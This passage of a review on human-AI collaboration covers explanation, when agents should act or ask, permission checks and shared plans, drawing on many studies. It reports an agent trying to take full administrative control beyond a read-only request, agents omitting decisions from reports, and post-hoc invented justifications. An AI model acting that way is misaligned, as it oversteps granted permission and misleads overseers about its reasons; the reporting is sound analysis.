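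*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a system in which the user and the robot can correct each other. The robot is a wheelchair with an arm, for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's stored information. It checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, has located one nearby, and can perform the action, and whether any condition for the action is missing. It then explains the first mismatch it finds, and the user can accept or dispute the explanation. For example, if the robot will not open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its records. If the robot has failed to detect an object, it can suggest moving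 the wheelchair to get a better view.

The researchers demonstrated the system on the real robot and tested its parts on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained every case in which the robot had not located an object. It was right about missing conditions 79% of the time and about how to recover 78% of the time. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers and agreed closely, but the same model had produced the answers. Nobody has yet tested whether the system helps its intended users.

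Letting the user overwrite the robot's record reverses the original assumption by treating the person as always right. That may be sensible when she can see the drawer and the robot's camera cannot. When either party could be wrong about the hotel, the agent would do better to call the hotel than to defer to whoever spoke last.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a framework in which neither party starts with a complete model. Each has a plan and a prediction of the other's plan. If $\pi_R$ and $\pi_H$ are the plans of the robot and the human, and a hat marks the other party's prediction, the two exchange explanations to reduce

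$$d(\hat{\pi}_R,\pi_R)+d(\hat{\pi}_H,\pi_H),$$

where $d$ measures how far a prediction is from the plan. Correction begins when the person interrupts or when the robot sees her do something it did not predict. In the second case the robot describes what it expected and what she did, and asks her to clear up the difference. A language model then works out which party lacks a fact and what the fact is. If the person lacked it, the robot asks her to restate it. (Conversation has its own ways of repairing such misunderstandings.)

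Moorman and colleagues specified the method and proposed an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but they reported no results. Each side would begin with correct but incomplete information, so the two could simply pool their facts. The experiment would not show how they would settle a contradiction such as the one about the hotel. The formula can also reach zero when both sides are wrong, as when the manager and the agent both think that €45,000 includes catering. For this or a similar reason, the researchers plan to measure accuracy separately, by counting the facts on which the person's final model differs from the truth.

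### An experiment on correcting goals

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments, which concerned priorities rather than facts. In it, 135 people played a game in which a human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map of 400 squares. The scouts have to find a safe path while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters. The researchers assigned these priorities, so "value alignment" in the title means something much narrower than making an AI serve what people really want.

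In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected it. To learn from her answers, the scouts assumed that a cooperative commander tends to accept routes that fit the true weights. They also assumed that she chooses her answers to teach, preferring those that will move their estimate towards the truth. This second assumption requires a second-order model, because the scouts have to represent what she believes about their current estimate.

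The researchers divided participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also read a short reason, for example that a route was among the best for saving time. The third read both the short reason and a full explanation of what the scouts would gain and give up and how their estimate of the weights was changing. The scouts learned in the same way in all three groups.

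| | Routes only | Short reason | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between scouts' estimate and true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Commander's understanding of the scouts' estimate | No improvement | Improved | Improved most |

The figures are Kendall correlations, which compare two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. If we ignore ties, they mean the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between the short and full explanations in this row was not significant.

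Explaining the scouts' plans to the commander therefore helped the scouts learn about her. The scouts' learning method was the same throughout, so the benefit must have come from commanders giving better answers when they knew what a route was for. But the full explanation improved commanders' understanding of the scouts without clearly improving their answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have been overloaded, or that the game gave them too few ways to respond, since accepting or rejecting three routes allows only eight combinations. A commander who could write "good route, but leave the gold" might have used more of what she knew.

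The groups did not differ in how much they trusted the scouts, possibly because the scouts always reached their destination in the end. The experiment shows that explanations can improve the models on both sides, but Yuan and colleagues left the effect on team performance to future work.

### Knowing what to correct

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the AI has the person's full model, that this model is written in the same planning language as the AI's own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the AI can. A real agent has only an estimate of the person's model.

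One answer is an explanation that works for several possible models, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls a conformant explanation. If the agent cannot tell whether the manager has heard about the museum's lower price, it can mention both the hotel's closure and the museum's security charge. The hall then looks cheapest to her either way, though she may be told a fact she doesn't need.

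Besch and colleagues avoid most of the problem by waiting for the user to ask a question. When a user asks why the robot cannot pick up the "greenish cup", she reveals that she thinks the robot can see one. An agent could learn just as much from "Why not the hotel?" This works only if the person notices something odd and asks about it, so it doesn't help with a manager who silently loses confidence in the agent without doing either.

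Language models may be able to estimate what people believe without being told. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents formed accurate beliefs at every level of recursion, such as beliefs about another's beliefs about their own. Reading a particular collaborator is harder. The general models made poor predictions about guides on the Map Task, so an agent that reasons well about nested beliefs may still start with wrong assumptions about what its collaborator believes.

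### Using the same words

An explanation also fails if its words mean different things to the two parties. Besch and colleagues' robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised the accuracy of explanations about missing conditions from 79% to 92%. The test had only 33 answers, so the gain was just four or five answers, but the cause of the errors was clear. Descriptions also misled the model, which concluded in an early trial that a "greenish mug" was present because the robot had recorded a green apple.

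Ordinary words can mislead people in the same way. If the agent writes that the hotel is "unavailable", the manager may think it is fully booked and ask to join a waiting list. "Closed for renovation until June" is less likely to mislead them.

### Giving the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the choice. Suppose the hotel really is closed, but the agent didn't check before booking the hall. It chose the hall because the hall came first in its search results, and it looked for a justification only when the manager asked. "The hotel is closed" is then true and makes the booking look sensible, but it is not why the agent booked the hall. The manager will expect the agent to check for closures next year, and it may not.

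The original form of model reconciliation largely rules this out, because the AI draws the plan and the explanation from the same list of facts. Besch and colleagues keep some of that protection, because their robot's stored conditions determine which actions it offers, and the language model only has to find the relevant condition and put it into words. When they gave the same language model a picture and a general description of the robot, without the stored information, its explanations were considerably less accurate. Accuracy here means matching the expected answer, so these scores do not show whether a language model can report the causes of its own decisions.

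An agent that uses a language model both to choose actions and to explain them may have no separate list of its reasons. It can write a plausible justification whether or not that justification influenced the choice. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tests a related skill, writing an explanation that makes two apparently contradictory statements compatible. An explanation succeeds if a judge model finds that the second statement now follows from the first. This skill is useful when an agent's booking contradicts what its user expected, but an invented reason could pass the test as easily as the real one.

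Outsiders often cannot settle the question by looking inside the model. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* notes that a mechanistic account of how the models it tested reason about beliefs was impossible because they are closed-source. The manager can still test the agent's behaviour. She could repeat the task several times, changing only the hotel's status to open. If the agent keeps booking the hall, the closure was probably not the reason. Checking a log of the agent's actions would be quicker. If the agent first opened the hotel's calendar an hour after paying the deposit on the hall, the closure cannot explain the booking.

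## Deciding when the AI should act, ask or wait

At half past five, the free hold on the central hall has thirty minutes left and the manager is in a meeting. The agent can book the hall, interrupt her with a question, or do nothing and let the hold lapse. Horvitz gave a rule for choices like this in his 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces. The agent estimates how likely the person is to want the action, then takes the option with the highest expected value for that person.

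### The rule and a worked example

Suppose the booking is worth 10 to the manager if she wants it and −30 if she doesn't, because the deposit is not refundable. Waiting is worth 0. A question costs her 2, for the interruption, but it reveals the answer, and the agent then books only if she says yes. If $p$ is the probability that she wants the booking, the expected values are

$$\text{act}=10p-30(1-p)=40p-30,\qquad \text{ask}=10p-2,\qquad \text{wait}=0.$$

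An agent that cannot ask should book only if $40p-30$ is above zero, which happens when $p$ is above 0.75. An agent that can ask should wait when $p$ is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and book without asking when it is higher.

| Probability that she wants it | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −26 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.50 | −10 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
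| 0.80 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |

Leaving aside the effect of the interruption, asking is worth $10p-\max(0,\,40p-30)$, the expected result with the answer minus the best expected result without it. This value peaks at 7.5 when $p=0.75$, where booking and waiting are equally good, and falls towards zero as the agent becomes certain either way. Asking is therefore never worthwhile if the interruption reduces the result by more than 7.5. If interrupting the manager's meeting reduces the result by 5 instead of 2, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.83.

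The other values also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to act is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. If letting the hall go would leave the manager 10 worse off when she wants it, an agent that cannot ask should book when the probability that she wants it is above 0.6, instead of 0.75.

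LookOut, Horvitz's email assistant, got its probabilities from a classifier he trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut had default values for the outcomes, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week. The agent could likewise ask the hall to extend the free hold. If extending the hold is worth 6 when the manager wants the hall and −1 when she doesn't, it is the best choice for $p$ between about 0.14 and 0.33, where the agent would otherwise wait or interrupt her.

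### How a wrong model distorts the choice

The agent gets $p$ from its model of the manager, so an error in that model can change what the agent does. After the manager's three rejections of out-of-town venues, the agent that ignores her false belief about the trains puts the odds at 64 to 1 that she prefers a central venue. If she wants the hall exactly when she prefers a central venue, $p$ is about 0.98 and the agent books without asking. An agent that thinks she is as likely as not to be wrong about the trains puts the odds at only about 5.5 to 1, so its $p$ is 0.85 and it asks.

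If the probability that she wants the hall is actually 0.5, asking gives an average result of 3. An agent that is too sure she wants it will book it, for an average of −10, and one that is too sure she doesn't will stay silent, for a result of 0. Wrongly staying silent is less harmful here but harder to correct, because a manager will complain about an unwanted booking but not about a hall she never heard was available. An agent that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to stay silent too often.

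The agent's model of her also includes how good or bad each outcome would be for her. An agent can be right that she probably wants the hall and still book it too readily because it underestimates how much she would mind losing the deposit.

### Finding a question worth asking

LookOut had to decide whether to ask about one possible goal. A language-model agent with an underspecified request, meaning an instruction that leaves open choices which matter to the person who gave it, could ask about almost anything. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$ after a conversation $h$ as

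$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Bigl[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Bigr]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h],$$

where $o$ is the person's answer, $y$ is a result the agent could produce and $U(y)$ is what that result is worth to her. For the booking, this gives the same value as before. But an agent writing a program or planning a conference can't list every possible result, and it doesn't know what each is worth to the person. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that an agent can calculate.

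In programming, an agent can test whether the answer to a question would change anything. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without training the model further. Suppose the manager asks for a program that lists the venues costing up to €45,000, cheapest first.

1. The model proposes questions over several rounds, sometimes with the earlier questions in view and sometimes without them, and merges duplicates. One question might be what to do with venues that haven't quoted a price.
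2. It writes two plausible answers to each question. Both must fit the request and differ only on the point in question. Here the program could leave out the venues without a price or put them at the end.
3. It discards questions that have nothing to do with what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To discard "What is the budget?", it has to cite the words that settle it.
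4. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs agree on it, which limits the effect of a stray bug. The question survives only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input. A list that includes a venue without a price would produce such a difference.
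5. It puts one surviving question to the user, then uses the reply to choose another or stop.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. The benchmark lists the questions that each underspecified task requires. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5. Its last column covers only the underspecified tasks.

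| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of needed questions it asked | Final programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 prompted directly | 59% | 15% | 62.5% |
| A second agent reviews whether to ask | 34% | 20% | 63.7% |
| Questions based on disagreement between sample programs | 20% | 29% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 50% | 37% | 64.6% |

When GPT-5.5 decided for itself when to ask, most of its questions were relevant, but it missed 85% of the questions it needed to ask. CONTRA found more than twice as many of the needed questions, yet the share of correct programs rose by only about two percentage points. GPT-5.5 may have usually guessed right on some of the choices it didn't ask about, and it may have failed to follow some of the answers it received. The researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may ask better questions.

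The small gain is also consistent with a limitation of the method. CONTRA checks whether an answer changes the program's behaviour, but not how likely each answer is or how much the person cares. If 99 managers in 100 would put the unpriced venues at the end, CONTRA still keeps the question of where to put them, whereas under Horvitz's rule the agent would usually skip it.

Some questions can wait until the work is done. The researchers also built a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that reviews each finished change and lists the choices the request left open. In one demonstration, a developer asked for support for a compression format called Brotli. The agent enabled every format that another software library could detect, and the plugin listed adding Brotli alone as an alternative. In a test on 40 tasks, the agent's reports omitted 116 of the 262 decisions the plugin listed.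 Asking afterwards works well for code, which a developer can change back, but an AI has to ask about a non-refundable deposit before paying it.

### Why more questions often do not help

When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. But when they let language models ask for the missing details, performance often levelled off or declined as the models asked more questions.

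In theory, an ideal decision-maker can ignore anything irrelevant in an answer, so the answer can't leave it worse off, apart from the time and effort that asking takes. Language models don't always ignore what is irrelevant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that irrelevant or unusable answers offset what the agent gained from the extra questions. Many of the questions were also about things users could not be expected to know. For example, a user can say which web address appears in an error message, but probably not which part of the program's internal logic failed.

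The researchers then trained a small model to ask about information that tends to matter and that users can supply. It matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. However, another language model played the user and could consult the full report to answer. A real user may know less or more than the report contains.

Experiments on other tasks give similar results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a separate questioning model to an agent that handled simulated retail and airline customers. Without questions, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. With an untrained questioner, which intervened 4.2 times per task, it completed 14.9%. The questioner was then trained with rewards for questions that raised the model's estimated probability of the customer's true goal. After training, it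 intervened only 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. Across five agents, the average improvement was 3.7%, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

Telling a model to use its judgement about when to ask may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) prompted a small language model to choose between answering a question about financial tables and asking for clarification. It asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than chance. They then trained the same model with a bonus for asking when a question was ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it was clear or answering when it was ambiguous. A separate reward depended on how much the user's reply helped to predict the right answer. The trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.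 The underlying model dates from 2024, so its results before training are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### A test with real users

Pranav M R and colleagues removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs and trained a small language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The model's reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. The researchers then tried their approach on people.

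In simulation, the model recovered 28% of the missing details before training and 78% afterwards, while asking the same number of questions. When it could not ask any, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

The researchers then recruited 76 people for 456 rounds of a picture-matching task. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, the results were closer to the photograph, even though people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534. But questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer, and the researchers did not measure how tiring people found this.

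The assistant asked a question at every turn and the person decided when to stop, so the experiment tested what to ask but not when. In simulations where the trained model could choose when to stop, it tended to stop too early. People also had the photograph in front of them throughout and knew exactly what they wanted. By contrast, a manager who has never thought about wheelchair access may have to form a preference before she can answer a question about it.

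### When to offer help

The manager may want help, but not at this moment. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at an email before they opened the scheduling tool. They took longer over longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared.

A delay can also help people think for themselves. *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations* (Natarajan, 2025) summarises two studies with 195 people who received sometimes faulty advice during a maths quiz and a card game. Delaying the advice made them less likely to over-rely on it. If the agent needs the manager's independent opinion of a caterer, it should probably get hers before giving its own.

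A system can let the person set when the AI steps in, which is simpler than predicting the right moment. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and a budget of $3 per puzzle. Each second cost one cent and each move by the AI cost five cents. One group could press a button for help. A second group set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in if they had done nothing for that long. A third group had no help.

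The button and timer groups performed about equally well, but people with the timer thought more highly of the AI. They also paused longer before help arrived, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 4.7. Perhaps the timer meant they didn't have to decide when to give up, or the extra time made the help feel more useful.

Neither kind of help got people further with the puzzles. People with help wasted fewer moves, but the timer group finished with less money than people without help. Liking an assistant is therefore poor evidence that its help was worth the price. The timer is also a limited form of initiative, since the person chose the delay and the number of moves in advance.

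### Stopping the person or taking control

The agent may also have to decide whether to stop the person from doing something. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. Each sees some hazards that the other misses, and both sometimes mistake safe ice for slippery ice or the reverse. When the person chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, refuse it, or make a different move.

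In a first study, 29 people played with five versions of the robot. One never intervened. The other four used the same rule for when to step in, but differed in whether they blocked the person's move or took control, and in whether they explained why. Teams scored higher with all four than with the robot that never intervened, and highest when the robot took control. Yet most people gave the top rank to the robot that blocked their move and explained why, and the bottom rank to the one that took control without explanation. The explanations did not improve scores, possibly because the game was simple.

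Whether an intervention helps depends partly on what the person does next. If the manager is about to offer the speaker the wrong week and the agent deletes her draft, she may just write it again. The intervention would then have cost time and goodwill for nothing. Natarajan and colleagues therefore built a robot that estimates each person's willingness to go along with it. In a simple version of their method, the robot starts with no information and treats every rate of compliance as equally likely. After $a$ acceptances and $r$ refusals, it puts the chance of another acceptance at

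$$\frac{a+1}{a+r+2}.$$

Three acceptances and one refusal give an estimate of 4/6, or about 67%. The robot uses such estimates to simulate how the game might continue and picks the response with the best expected score.

In a second study, 25 people scored higher with this robot than with robots that followed the fixed rule, and 68% liked it best. This robot could vary both when and how it intervened, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling compliance. In simulations, a version with no model of the person did worse, especially when the simulated player was unskilled, which supports the view that modelling compliance helps. People played only two rounds with each robot, too few to show whether they would tire of being overruled.

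The right choice may also depend on later decisions. If the agent asks the manager about the napkins at noon, she may ignore its question about the deposit at half past five. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes that the AI take into account how responsive the person is and who has the initiative when it plans. The AI could then save her attention for later decisions, or go ahead alone while she is unlikely to respond. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experimental results.

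### Questions and interruptions in practice

The best usage data come from programming, where many people now work with agents for hours at a time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mainly intervened when the agent departed from the task's purpose, scope or direction. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

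Developers also rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine their requests as they go, according to an analysis of 11,579 sessions by Tang and colleagues, cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). An agent that asked every open question at the start would often ask about things its user had not yet decided.

Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude Code asks questions and how often people interrupt it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. The interruption rate is 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. According to another summary, by Darwin AI, the agent stopped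 most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) and only 13% of the time to clarify a vague request, while people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context (32%).

People may interrupt an agent more often even if it isn't getting worse. Someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong, which someone who approves every step has little reason to do. The figures also can't measure how often the agent failed to ask a necessary question, the main weakness in the CONTRA tests.

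In a permission prompt, an AI agent asks the person to approve a particular command, such as deleting a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Most commands were probably harmless, but people also seem to approve them out of habit. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

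This undermines the assumption in Horvitz's rule that asking reveals the right answer. If the manager wants a booking with probability 0.9, a question prevents an average loss of $0.1\times30=3$, which is more than the loss of 2 from asking. But if she catches only 13.6% of the bookings she would regret, the question prevents a loss of about 0.4, and the agent would do better not to ask. Each unnecessary prompt can also make her less careful with the next one.

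Anthropic's remedy is an automated check that lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% still got through. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool with a similar check, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in that mode.

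### Authority, permission and confidence

An automated check decides whether a command goes ahead, using powers that people have given it. In most of the systems described here, the person keeps final authority. LookOut's users could dismiss it, puzzle solvers could press a button to stop the AI's moves, and players on the frozen lake could oppose the robot. The robot with the fixed rule gave way if the player insisted.

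Such controls only help while an action can still be stopped. If the manager learns about a non-refundable deposit after the agent has paid it, she can no longer use a stop button to prevent the payment. For irreversible actions, she has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking her.

Permission of this kind depends on what she, or someone with authority over her, has allowed, whereas confidence is how sure the agent is of what she wants. The agent may be 99% sure that she wants the catering contract signed, but if the finance department has withdrawn her right to sign it, the agent has no right to sign it for her. If she has allowed the agent to pay deposits of up to €5,000, but it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants this one paid, it should still ask. The agent should therefore apply Horvitz's rule only to actions it has permission to take.

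Separate permissions can set limits that hold even when the agent's probability estimates are wrong. A very large penalty for unauthorised actions wouldn't give the same protection, because it relies on those estimates. If an unwanted payment counted as −1,000 instead of −30, the agent would pay without asking only when it put the probability that the user wanted the payment above 0.998. But the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested were all overconfident about their chances of success. Anthropic's automated check includes limits that don't depend on such an estimate. For example, it is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command herself.

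Anthropic also describes a case in which an agent had the right goal but tried to take more power than it needed. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check blocked this because the role went beyond the request, and understanding the user's goal did not give Claude permission to control the whole account.

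Strict limits can also block actions the manager would approve. If she is on a flight at half past five and the deposit is above the agent's limit, she may lose a hall even though the agent has correctly identified it as one she wants. She can reduce that risk by giving conditional permission before she leaves, such as allowing the agent to pay up to €8,000 if the speaker accepts the second week before six.

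## Agreeing on a plan and keeping it current

Permission to pay up to €8,000 if the speaker accepts before six covers only one payment on one evening. For the rest of the conference, the manager and the agent need a plan. If each made one alone, both might intend to hold the conference in the central hall in the second week of May, but their plans could diverge as soon as circumstances changed.

### What a joint plan adds

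Suppose that in March the hall's owner tells the agent that the roof has failed an inspection and the hall will be closed throughout May. If the agent has only its own plan, it can drop the hall and move on to other work. That plan doesn't require it to tell the manager, who then orders 200 programmes with the wrong address.

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque ruled this out in *Teamwork* (1991), which defines what it takes for two parties to share a goal instead of merely having the same one. Roughly, there are three conditions:

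1. Both believe that they haven't reached the goal yet.
2. Both want to reach it.
3. Each will keep pursuing the goal until both believe that they have reached it, that they can't, or that the reason for it has gone. If one party learns this first, it may stop pursuing the goal but must try to let the other know.

All of this must also be mutual belief, meaning that each party believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

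The third condition creates a duty to report. The agent may stop working on the hall in March, but it has to tell the manager why. It also has to report success, because otherwise she may book the hall again. The manager has the same duty. If the company cancels the conference and she doesn't tell the agent, it may go on sending invitations. For an AI, commitment in this sense means only that it keeps the goal on record, acts on it and reports when it stops.

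A shared goal leaves open who does what. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed that problem with their theory of SharedPlans in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). A SharedPlan includes a "recipe", a set of steps that together achieve the goal. The plan is full once the parties have agreed on every step and somebody has taken on each one. Few plans start that way, so Grosz and Kraus also defined partial SharedPlans. In January the manager and the agent may have agreed only that the agent will find a venue, that she will find the speakers, and that somebody will have to feed 200 people. This already counts as a joint plan if they are committed to the conference and to working out the missing parts.

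The parties don't need to know each other's steps in detail. The manager has to believe that the agent can find a venue, but doesn't need to know how it will compare forty quotes. Each party also has to intend that the other's part succeeds, which is weaker than intending to do that part. If the caterer's delivery would block the only loading door during the manager's sound check, the agent should move the delivery, even though the sound check isn't its job.

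### Common ground

Both theories depend on mutual belief, and sending a message isn't enough to produce it. When the agent emails "The hall is closed in May", the manager may not read it for two days, or may think it means the museum's hall. The news becomes part of their common ground only when both know it and know that they both know it.

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), described how people establish that they understand each other. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of understanding it. She may acknowledge it ("OK, I'll stop the printers") or check it ("Do you mean the one by the station?"). If she has misunderstood, either of them can correct the mistake ("No, the museum is fine, it's the central hall"). A reply that makes sense only if she understood can replace an explicit "OK".

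Taken literally, mutual belief would require endless confirmations, since the agent would have to know that the manager knows that it knows. Clark and Brennan argue that people stop confirming when they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand. The agent can take silence as acceptance when it reports the colour of the napkins, but it should wait for a reply when it proposes giving up the hall. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so they often send a rough message and let the listener ask about it instead of composing a perfect one. The easiest method depends on the medium. On the phone, the manager can say "uh-huh" while the other person is still talking. Email doesn't allow that, but both sides can reread it.

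### How well language models do it

Early chatbots did little to establish shared understanding with users. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations between people about emotional support, English lessons and charitable donations, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader. Its turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain an acknowledgement, a clarifying question or a follow-up question. In the support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 11%. A different prompt raised its rate to 42%, but it still often asked at points where people did not. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

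Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. In a third set of conversations, people playing the assistant also asked in only 2% of turns, which weakens the evidence against the chatbots. Users' corrections are stronger evidence, since they made up 18% of users' turns with the chatbots but only 3% with the human assistants, although the tasks differed. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of users' first turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after one such turn the chance that the next would do so was 30%. Some of these users may have had harder requests.

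*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a task that requires mutual understanding, because researchers can't tell from logs whether two parties understood each other. Forty people each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. A helper could see the target pattern and told a worker which four of 24 similar pieces to place and where. In half the sessions, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

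Pairs made up of a person and GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the helper could see the work. Human pairs in earlier research made up for a missing view by talking more, but these pairs asked for clarification and repaired mistakes less often when the helper couldn't see. One worker asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction. Repairs also didn't last. One person told the model to place a striped piece and then to rotate it by 90 degrees, and had to correct the same piece again in the next puzzle. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles. The study had no human pairs to compare directly, and newer models may do better than GPT-4.1. Still, the results suggest that the manager could benefit from keeping the bookings in a calendar that both she and the agent can see, so that a misunderstanding shows up as a wrong entry.

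### When the plan changes during a conversation

Over several weeks, the manager will add requirements, change some and consider others that she then drops. The agent has to work out which ones still apply.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), the first large test of giving models a task piece by piece, found that the performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39% compared with getting the whole task at once. The models tended to guess the missing details early, propose a solution and then stick to it. Later studies questioned how much of the loss came from the conversation itself. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that for some systems, much of it appeared even when researchers reworded a question as a set of clues and sent them in a single message. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the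 original test's simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the loss. A manager who corrects the agent's wrong guesses should therefore see a smaller decline.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested language models with simulated users who changed their minds. Each conversation contained two late additions, two revisions and two switches to a related task. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on software problems.

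A rejected idea is a stricter test because it should change nothing. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several versions of 414 tasks. In one task, a shopper needs the price of four bags, suggests buying two, and then either accepts or rejects the change. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

| What the user does | Whole task in one message | Task spread over several messages |
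|---|---|---|
| Proposes no change | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Clarifies a detail without changing it | – | 51.0% |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Scores fell by about eight percentage points when the user merely mentioned a change and rejected it, and the new errors often contained the rejected content. However, when the task was spread over several messages, Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better on tasks with tools after a rejected change, and GPT-5.6 stayed at 85% or above on programming whatever the user did. Still, the results in the first column suggest a simple precaution. After a long discussion in which the manager considered the museum and rejected it, she could start a new conversation with one message that states the current plan and leaves the museum out.

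More recent tests show smaller declines for some models. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. The automated judge had no access to the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down some answers that correctly reused them. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5's ability to use evidence from earlier exchanges declined little as the state of the conversation changed, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open models declined more.

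### Plans in files and memory

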